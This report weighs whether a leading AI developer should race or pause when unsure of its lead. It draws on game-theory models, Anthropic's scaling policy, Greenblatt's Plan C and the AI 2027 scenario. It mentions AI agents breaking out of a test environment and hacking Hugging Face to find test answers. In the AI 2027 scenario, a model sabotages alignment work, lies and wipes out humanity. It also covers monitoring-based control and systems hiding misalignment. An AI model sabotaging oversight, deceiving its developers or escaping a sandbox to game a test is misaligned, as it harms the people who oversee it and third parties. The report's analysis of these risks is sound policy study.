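# Racing as a precaution: how an AI leader should decide when it is unsure of its lead

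## The choice facing an AI leader that does not know its lead

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. The leader is the developer or state that appears to have the most capable systems. Its lead, or margin, is roughly the number of months its nearest rival will need to match what the leader has today. The leader can use some of that time for safety, for example by testing a model for longer or holding back the next one until its researchers understand why the last one misbehaved. But it does not know how much time it has. Slowing down may let a rival win the race if the lead is smaller than it looks, while continuing at full speed risks catastrophe unnecessarily if the lead is larger.

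Racing means developing at full speed, with only the precautions that take no time. Pausing or slowing means giving up development time to lower the risk of disaster, a catastrophe caused by unsafe AI that harms everyone, including whoever wins the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), presents a mathematical model in which two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a full pause) to one (racing). A firm that pauses keeps what it has built and can restart at any time. Precautionary racing is when a leader races because its lead might be smaller than it looks.

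### Why the lead is uncertain

Rivals keep their best models to themselves. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether future top models should stay internal permanently. Public leaderboards cannot rank a model that nobody outside the company has seen, yet buyers, policymakers and the press use them to decide who is ahead, according to the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field.

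Rivals often learn of each other's progress from announcements. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an unreleased model, stronger than the GPT-6 Astra it had launched days before, had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased research version of Claude. A competitor can learn from such news that a strong model exists, but not when its training finished or what successors are already in training. The detection lag is the delay before one developer learns what another has built, or whether it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that a long lag makes restraint harder to keep up, because a firm that breaks away from a shared slow pace can build a larger lead before its rival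 responds.

Leads also change hands. Google declared a "code red" over OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2022, and three years later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared one over Google's Gemini 3 (Goldman, 2025). At about the same time, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reported a near-consensus among insiders that Anthropic was pulling ahead, especially in coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision. These judgments need not conflict, because a company can be first in coding and second in something else. The size of its lead therefore depends on which ability will decide the race, and nobody knows that in advance.

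Even a leader that knew its lead to the week would not know from that alone its capability gap, which is how much more able its systems are than a rival's at a given moment. The gap also depends on how fast the field is moving. When progress is slow, a rival three months behind has nearly the same product. Three months could mean a much larger gap during takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it (a fast takeoff is one that lasts months or less). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI.

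### What slowing buys

Extra time helps only if there is useful work to do in it, so Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so safety researchers had little to study. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong.

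That is a forecast about research nobody has done yet, and not everyone in the industry shares it. Some insiders who spoke to Mills believe the problem of controlling the most advanced models is fixable, while others are unconvinced and want companies to stop training new ones. The actual slowdowns have been short compared with a year or two. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic delayed its next model's pre-training, the first large stage of training, by six weeks.

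### What being overtaken could mean

A company that falls behind can lose customers and investors, though it may well survive. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that many in the industry are betting that several AI companies can win, and that one investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic was more worried that a single company would become dominant. A company that cares about safety has another reason to stay ahead, which is to influence the others. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company shows others that careful practices are possible, and that it can do more to raise their standards if it leads. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

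The stakes sound different for a state. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Similar thinking appeared in 2024, when a US government commission, cited in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), advised Congress to set up a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

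How bad it is to lose the race depends on who loses and to whom. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, represents this with a single number, enmity (e). A leader with e = 0 does not mind who builds safe AI first, while a leader with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Two companies in the same country might have a low e toward each other and a much higher e toward a company backed by a hostile government.

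### The situation in late 2026

There is no agreed ranking of AI companies or countries. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), an opinion piece critical of Amodei, described Anthropic as winning the race. That same month, GPT-6 Astra prompted OpenAI's leaders to invoke the arrival of AGI. Between countries, Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap in model performance between the United States and China had effectively closed. The strongest American models remain unreleased, and the people in charge of them say they want to go slower. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12 the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that any of them could in theory slow down at any time, but the companies'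 proposals depend on the others joining in and, to some extent, on regulation. No new laws had followed by the start of December. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

The condition "if others do" was already explicit in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Someone asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and Amodei's "I would prefer that", and infer that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. But the two remarks come from different panels. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow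 down. The world’s too busy to help*, Amodei was agreeing with Hassabis's wish for a "slightly slower pace", and nobody had asked him about a pause. This matters because in November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two men did agree on the obstacle. Hassabis said that a pause would take international collaboration, and Amodei said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

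Players in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if they were certain that the other side had stopped. Hassabis said the opposite, though news reports often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* does. Fudenberg and Koh separate the two cases. When the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops, so the firms face a coordination problem. Neither case quite covers a leader whose lead is so large that it could slow down alone and still finish first.

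### A worked example

An example written for this report, with invented figures, shows what is at stake in that possibility. The leader has one rival. Its lead is either wide enough for a pause or too narrow for one, and it must choose before it finds out which.

If the leader races, it builds the decisive system first whether its lead is wide or narrow, with a 20% risk of disaster. If it pauses and the lead is wide, it still finishes first, and the additional safety work reduces the risk to 5%. If it pauses and the lead is narrow, the rival wins, and the rival's system also carries a 20% risk.

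The outcomes take their values from Armstrong and colleagues. The leader's own safe win counts as 1, a disaster as 0 no matter who causes it, and a rival's safe win as 1 − e. With e = 0.5, the leader places a rival's safe win halfway between its own win and a disaster. Each option is then worth the probability of avoiding disaster times the value of the winner's success:

- Racing, with either lead: 0.80 × 1 = 0.80
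- Pausing with a wide lead: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95
- Pausing with a narrow lead: 0.80 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.40

| | The lead is wide | The lead is narrow |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader races** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Leader pauses** | 0.95 | 0.40 |

If its lead is wide, the leader loses 0.15 by racing, because it takes four times the necessary risk. If its lead is narrow, it loses 0.40 by pausing. The relative size of these losses determines how sure the leader must be that its lead is wide before pausing is the better choice on average.

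The value of 0.40 assumes that pausing with a narrow lead does not reduce the risk, which stays at 20%, and changes only who wins. The whole loss from pausing therefore comes from enmity (e). The value rises to 0.72 at e = 0.1 and to 0.80 at e = 0, where racing no longer has any advantage over pausing. At e = 1 it falls to zero. Two leaders with identical information about their rivals could therefore reasonably make opposite choices because one minds losing more.

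People inside the industry do talk about risks on the order of the example's 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. His estimate covers the whole field over ten years, though, while the one in the example is for a single system.

The table includes only two speeds, but a real leader could slow by a third, or stop for six weeks and then reconsider. It also leaves out the value of what the leader might learn about its rival during a pause.

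The example also assumes that the rival never reacts. A real rival might see the pause and slow down too, or it might use the pause to catch up. If Amodei is right that being ahead accelerates the field, racing can also change what rivals do, and a leader that races to protect its lead may shrink it.

Most leaders also have more than one rival. An American company might have a comfortable margin over Chinese developers and almost none over another American company, and it would probably assign the two a different e. And the table omits the danger from systems that already exist. In *Racing to Ruin* that danger is zero, because the hazard comes only from developing the technology further and ends when development stops. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, systems that have advanced beyond the state of safety research stay dangerous during a pause. An Anthropic spokesperson took the second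 view, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

People give three main answers to the leader's choice. Some would race until the lead is clear, because a leader that has let a rival win may get no second chance. Others would slow down by as much as the lead probably allows and accept some risk of misjudging it. A third group would slow down even at the risk of losing the lead, because they fear a disaster more than a rival's victory.

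## The case for racing until the lead is clear

Many people who would race until the lead is clear take the danger from AI seriously. They argue that when several companies are building advanced AI, one company's caution cannot remove the risk that the others create. Anthropic gives the fullest written version of this argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. It argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

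The worked example in the previous section does not reflect this argument because it gives both developers' systems the same 20% risk of disaster. Suppose instead that the rival is careless and its system carries a 40% risk, which is also an invented figure. With e = 0.5, pausing with a narrow lead is then worth 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30, down from 0.40. With e = 0, it is worth 0.60, while racing is still worth 0.80. So even a leader that does not care who builds safe AI first can have a reason to race, as long as it is right that its rival is more dangerous.

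Every developer is tempted to believe that it is more likely than its rivals to do good. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in the summer of 2026, describes the effect of this belief in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). It gives employees an altruistic reason to keep their company ahead and makes compromises on safety easier to justify. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

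Influence is another reason to stay ahead. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He grants in a footnote that this also works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes that concession further in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), where he argues that a company can raise standards from second place and that racing for first makes the others race too. The argument for staying ahead therefore depends partly on how much influence a company loses by slipping from first to a close second, which nobody seems to have measured. A company would presumably lose much more by falling so far behind that recruits and regulators stop paying attention.

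Another argument for racing is that a month of lead given up now won't be available later, when it would do more for safety. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander opposes the idea that companies worried about AI must stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA), whatever their rivals do. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If nobody can get one, he wants the worried companies to build as long a lead as possible over their less worried rivals, then pause together for as long as that lead lasts. They would use the pause for alignment research with AI systems on the brink of superintelligence, and release a superintelligence they hope is aligned just before their rivals could release one. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one. Until the pause began, the companies would act much like companies that never meant to slow down.

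### From a promise to pause to a condition

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Many readers concluded that Anthropic would pause on its own if it had to.

The commitment had an escape clause in a footnote, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organization GovAI. The 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the company's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also make the case for regulation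 to the US government.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned some stricter future measures into industry-wide recommendations, which it will not commit to following alone. These include security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

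The rest of the promise is in Appendix A, a short list of commitments that depend on competitors. The most important one has two conditions. First, Anthropic must have developed, or be about to develop, a "highly capable" model. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable once it determines either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled or will double, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Second, Anthropic must have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". If both conditions hold, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may end the delay earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

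Anthropic therefore needs clear evidence to start the delay but only a change of belief to end it. It does not define "soon" or "significant", and it judges for itself whether the conditions hold. It admits in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgment.

Second, Anthropic commits to matching its competitors, and delaying if it needs to, when all those that have such models or are close to having them can make strong safety arguments. Third, it will try to copy a rival's better safety measure when the cost is comparable, though it will not necessarily delay to do so.

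| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay until it can make a strong safety argument |
| All that have one, or soon will, have strong safeguards | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are as good |
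| It cannot tell | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | No required delay |
| One is passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No required delay |

The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell how close its rivals are. Before 2026, it could relax its safeguards only after establishing that a rival was getting ahead, so it had to keep them when in doubt. Now it must delay only if it has established that no rival is close, so it can keep racing while it is unsure.

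Permission to race does not oblige a developer to race. In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In the current policy, Anthropic goes slightly further and says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where Appendix A does not apply.

Anthropic has visibly used that freedom once, when it announced a six-week delay in November 2026. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reposted by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused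 For Six Weeks*). Anthropic therefore slowed down even though it considered its lead small, which goes against a strict reading of the view it wrote into its policy.

The policy also adds a check when Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers. Its Risk Report, a safety assessment published every three to six months, must then set out what the company knows about how those competitors compare. If the comparison plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. Outsiders could then see that the company had relied on this argument, although it may redact the details.

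### Karnofsky's reasons and GovAI's assessment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, accepts that dropping the implied unilateral pause is its biggest change. Williams and Freund report several of his reasons. Even the existing protections took great effort to develop, and he thinks no one can currently achieve the very highest level of security. He also does not expect sufficient regulation, which counts against unilateral commitments because he had always seen them mainly as preparation for rules that would bind everyone.

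Another reason for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a danger threshold, because crossing one could lead to very burdensome measures or even a pause.

Later events give this last reason a little support. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a November 10 securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. It might have been slower to say so under the old rules. But a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such things, and Anthropic had also redefined the threshold in the meantime.

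Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. If Anthropic had kept its pause commitment, they argue, it would eventually have had to choose between pausing, which would mean falling behind, and invoking the escape clause. In their view, the escape clause would have given it an incentive to play down how much risk its models added. They already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that retains a commitment it will not follow.

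This is a good argument for candor, but it does not settle whether a leader in doubt should race. Williams and Freund also see a drawback to the change. A pause by a leading company would have been a credible signal of serious danger and might have pushed others to act. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which a company finds an unacceptable risk but justifies releasing the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. And if the problem is that no company is in a position to act alone, they say, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals for legislation, published in November, partly address that complaint.

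Other companies had already made their safeguards depend on competitors, though doubt about a competitor did not always favor racing. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer built or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It had to confirm this rigorously, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. So if OpenAI was unsure about a rival, its safeguards stayed in place, much as under Anthropic's older policy. Google DeepMind committed to less, writing in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It did not specify how sure it had to be about what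 the others were doing.

### The same argument between states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the argument, applied to states, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage and wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China. He also argued that a large lead would leave time for safety work, because a country two years ahead could spend an extra six months on alignment at the critical point, while one only two months ahead would have no time to spare.

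*2028*, a paper Anthropic published in May 2026 about the competition between the United States and China, makes a related case. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead but calls such estimates necessarily uncertain. In the first of its two scenarios, the United States enforces its chip export controls more tightly and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second scenario, the United States does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

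Anthropic expects a close race between the United States and China to be bad for safety in both countries. Companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks a large American lead would relieve that pressure and give the United States more influence over AI safety in China.

As evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, Anthropic notes that only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test that used a common jailbreaking method to make openly malicious requests. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek went along with 94% of them, while American reference models went along with 8%. These figures concern transparency and misuse. They support the claim that a Chinese lead would make dangerous tools easier to get,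 but they are much weaker evidence about which country would be better at keeping control of a superintelligent system.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with the companies that its proposals would hold back. Its proposed export controls and measures against distillation also differ from racing, because they would widen the lead by slowing the rival and would not require American developers to give up any precaution. A government could agree with Anthropic about the value of a lead and still want its own companies to go slower.

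The paper also doesn't say how large a lead should be before a country uses it. It describes the 12 to 24 months as "breathing room" for setting rules and norms. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line where one side wins for good, while Anthropic expects the contest to continue. But if the contest never ends, a country can always find a reason to save its lead for later.

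### A condition that secrecy can defeat

The main objection to racing until the lead is clear is that it may never become clear. Appendix A obliges Anthropic to delay only if it has clear evidence about models that its rivals keep secret, including models they have not trained yet, and the rivals have little reason to provide that evidence.

Anthropic does not give them such evidence either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect secrets that might help its rivals move faster. That may be a sensible precaution, but a competitor trying to work out how close Anthropic was would not have that evidence.

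Even specialists with extensive access can find it hard to judge a single company's progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the automated-research threshold by mid-July. The threshold is a twofold acceleration, and Anthropic had estimated that its own was below that. Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward the threshold not having been crossed. Anthropic also acknowledged in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration in its own development only afterward. It would have far less information about an acceleration at OpenAI.

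The determination of November 10 makes this a practical problem. Anthropic based it on what it expects from future models, and Appendix A covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop". The first condition for a delay is therefore arguably met, although the filing gives no date for those models. For the second condition, it is hard to imagine what would count as clear evidence that no other American company will soon catch up when these companies are a few months apart. CA23, a pseudonymous critic on the forum LessWrong, expects in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic will end up with less than a month of lead to use.

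Two careful companies could keep each other racing. Suppose both adopt Appendix A and secretly have highly capable models. Neither has clear evidence that the other is far behind, so neither has to delay, even if both would like to. The commitment about competitors with strong safeguards helps only if each has strong evidence of how safe the other's models are. Anthropic hopes that developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" that they take safety seriously, which would supply some of that evidence. A company may be more willing to show its safeguards than its capabilities, but METR's experience suggests the two are hard to separate.

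Supporters of the policy can reply that the opposite rule has the same flaw. A leader that promised to hold back until it had clear evidence of a close rival might not get that evidence until the rival overtook it. If secrecy makes both rules unreliable, the choice between them depends on which mistake would be worse. But a leader does not have to wait for clear evidence either way. If it thinks it is probably three months ahead, it can risk part of that lead and keep the rest. Anthropic's six-week delay looks more like this approach than like anything in Appendix A.

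## The case for slowing by as much as the lead probably allows

A leader can also budget its lead by estimating how many months it is ahead, keeping some in reserve in case the estimate is wrong, and using the rest for safety when they will do the most good. This requires only a rough idea of how wrong the estimate could be, not clear evidence about rivals. In Aschenbrenner's example, a country uses six months of a two-year lead for alignment, which leaves a very large reserve of eighteen months.

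### How long a pause could last

Suppose a leader estimates its lead at six months, but the true lead is equally likely to be anywhere from three to nine months (all the figures here are invented). The rival keeps working at its usual speed, so each month of pause shortens the lead by a month. The leader also wants at least one month of lead left when it resumes, because it will have to go on working carefully with a rival close behind.

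| Length of pause | Chance that the rival overtakes the leader | Chance that the leader ends with less than a month of lead, or none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 0% | 17% |
| 4 months | 17% | 33% |
| 5 months | 33% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 67% |

A two-month pause leaves the leader with its reserve even in the worst case, so a pause of that length is hard to argue against if it would make the leader's systems any safer. A four-month pause has a one in six chance of losing the lead. A leader with low enmity might accept that risk for two more months of safety work, but a government that sees a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster probably would not. A leader that pauses for its whole estimated lead has about an even chance of losing it.

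All of this depends on the error being at most three months. If the possible leads instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months, the true lead falls outside the range about a third of the time. A two-month pause then has a 9% chance of letting the rival overtake, and there is a 2% chance that the leader was never ahead.

The example could also overstate how much of the lead a pause would use up, because rivals learn from the leader. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting team at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. If a third of a rival's speed came from the leader's continuing progress, a three-month pause would shrink the lead by only two months.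 In practice the rival would probably slow down only after a delay, since it could go on copying what the leader had already built.

### When a month is worth most

The time available for safety work depends on who is willing to make it a priority. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes four scenarios. In Plan A, a strong international agreement provides about ten years. In Plan B, the US government makes lead time a national security priority, which gives developers one to three years. Plan C requires only a leading company that is two to nine months ahead and willing to use much of that lead for safety. In Plan D, the company is unwilling, and a small number of concerned employees do what they can.

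Plan C is the purest version of the budget view. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a rough draft of a roadmap for how a responsible company should carry out the plan with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company keeps improving its AI systems until they are capable enough to take over both AI research and the continuing work of making AI safe. It then stops making them more capable and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to do that work. It reserves some of the lead because the systems that take over will need time to build their own successors safely.

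The company waits that long because AI speeds up safety research too. If AI made safety researchers three times as productive, they would do as much work in a two-month pause as in six months without its help. They would also be studying systems much closer to the dangerous ones. But the roadmap predicts that beyond a certain point smarter AI would not speed up the research further, because people would still have to understand the results well enough to check them.

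Saving the lead for later makes sense only if the company survives until then. The *Distillation* points out that the roadmap assumes, without saying so, that the danger before the planned stopping point is fairly low. Control techniques, meaning monitoring and restrictions that prevent an AI from doing harm even if it tries to, would have to keep working until then. The roadmap accepts some risk of losing control in this period to have more time later. If control looked likely to fail before that point, the company would have a reason to stop earlier.

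The leader could also slow down earlier if its lead were unusually large, or if its security were so bad that its Chinese rivals advanced mainly by stealing its models and methods. In the second case, an early slowdown is "basically free", because those rivals have less to steal.

Even a company that did all this well would be in serious danger. The roadmap says that the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI. It recommends the plan as the best use of a few months, but says companies probably won't behave even that reasonably.

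### The vote in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario whose two endings depend on what the leader does with a very short lead. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to do nearly all its research. In the fall of 2027, its staff find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment work and thinking about deception. The evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to slow down.

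In one ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside experts, catches its AI system Agent-4 lying and replaces it with a model whose reasoning people can read. The new model speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain's rival DeepCent has caught up.

OpenBrain gets its lead back because the president makes five trailing American companies sell it most of their computing power. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times what DeepCent has, and by February 2028 it is slightly ahead again with a model that people can trust. OpenBrain had used up every month of its lead and needed the extra chips to recover. A leader without a government willing to force such a sale could not count on the same result.

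In the other ending, OpenBrain carries on at nearly full speed, and its misaligned AI eventually wipes out humanity. Humans stay in control in the slowdown ending, but a small group of executives and officials ends up with enormous power.

The vote is fictional, so it is not evidence of how likely a two-month lead is to be enough. The slowdown ending came from asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point, so it was always going to succeed. AI 2027 explicitly does not recommend it. Kokotajlo went further in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, calling a last-minute pause by one developer a "terrifying path" and not something to aim for.

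### Slowing down without spending the lead

Amodei wants to slow down now. In the first of his two essays on pacing, he hopes for an extra year or two to learn from current models, but he gives no figure for how much the extra time would reduce the risk.

Amodei also thinks waiting has become dangerous. During a test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answers. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the early period that the roadmap treats as fairly safe could include a catastrophe.

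Amodei's proposal differs from Plan C in who slows down. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult, and later to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. If every American company slows down by the same amount, none falls behind another. Amodei therefore says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. He commits Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have so they can check whether it keeps its promises.

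A general slowdown removes much of the apparent conflict between slowing now and saving the lead for later. When all the competitors slow together, none of them loses its position, so there is less reason to save that time for later. A company's own lead is scarce and can be used only once. A leader could support a general slowdown today and still keep its private lead for the point when AI can do most of the safety research.

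This argument doesn't cover China, because a slowdown among American companies does reduce their lead over Chinese ones. In his second essay, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* likewise treats a longer American lead over China as a way to gain more time for managing risks. How much American companies can slow down without losing their lead therefore depends partly on policy.

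In the second essay, Amodei also proposes a legal speed limit, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. Amodei expects an American lead over Chinese models of about 6 to 12 months at most, and one 90-day wait fits easily within that. Two would use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace, and much stronger models now arrive often enough that a second wait might come within the year. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how much export controls, or having no American models to copy, would slow China.

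### Why a leader might never slow down

Under the budget view, a company should limit itself using an estimate of its lead that only it can see. If it wants to keep racing, it can always choose a pessimistic estimate or enlarge the reserve. It could justify adding another month to the reserve by citing news of a strong rival model, or even a long silence from that rival.

When a lead is narrow, a strict reserve leaves no time for a pause. If the leader in the example had estimated its lead at four months instead of six, with the same possible error of three months, its true lead could be as short as one month. It would need that month for its reserve, so it could not pause. American companies are usually less than four months apart. A leader that insists on keeping its reserve even in the worst case will therefore behave much like one that races until its lead is clear.

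To get a different result, the leader has to accept some chance of losing. Anthropic seems to have done so when it delayed for six weeks in November. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, but the company delayed only the pre-training of one model, so it probably gave up less than that. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not, and that sometimes it had no real choice.

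A short delay also limits the damage from a bad estimate of the lead. A leader that stops for six weeks can reassess its rivals before deciding whether to stop for six more. It may not learn much in that time, but it will have risked only part of its lead on the first estimate.

Finding the right moment to slow down is harder. In *AI 2027*, the safety team asks for Agent-4 to be put on hold in September, but OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is close. The committee votes to slow down only after a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press. The roadmap predicts that real companies will similarly tend to push past the planned stopping point. Slowing down a little later will always look more useful, because next month's AI will be better at safety research, and there may be no obvious sign that the best moment has come.

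A company could make this less likely by choosing in advance which capabilities will trigger a pause and how much lead it will keep, and by letting outside evaluators check both. A legal waiting period would go further by taking the decision away from the company. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts doubted any single company could credibly slow down on its own, and that the labs wanted government-backed guidance that would hold them all to the same rules. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a company can take a small step alone, but Amodei hopes for a year or two.

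The November finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier doesn't prove that it isn't pacing itself. AI now does much of the research, so a company could hold back considerably and still move faster than it did in 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, makes the same point about policy, noting that "paced" automated research might still improve AI much faster than today. Outsiders can't tell from speed alone whether a company is using any of its lead for safety, because they would also need to know how fast it could have gone.

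### If a few months are not enough

Kokotajlo objects that Plan C allows too little time, however well a company uses it. He expects that developers will have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. They also can't rely on trial and error, because a misaligned system that understands its situation could hide the problem until it was too late to fix. He finds the idea of doing all this in three months absurd ("Most things take more than three months"), thinks it will probably take more than a year, and isn't sure a decade would be enough.

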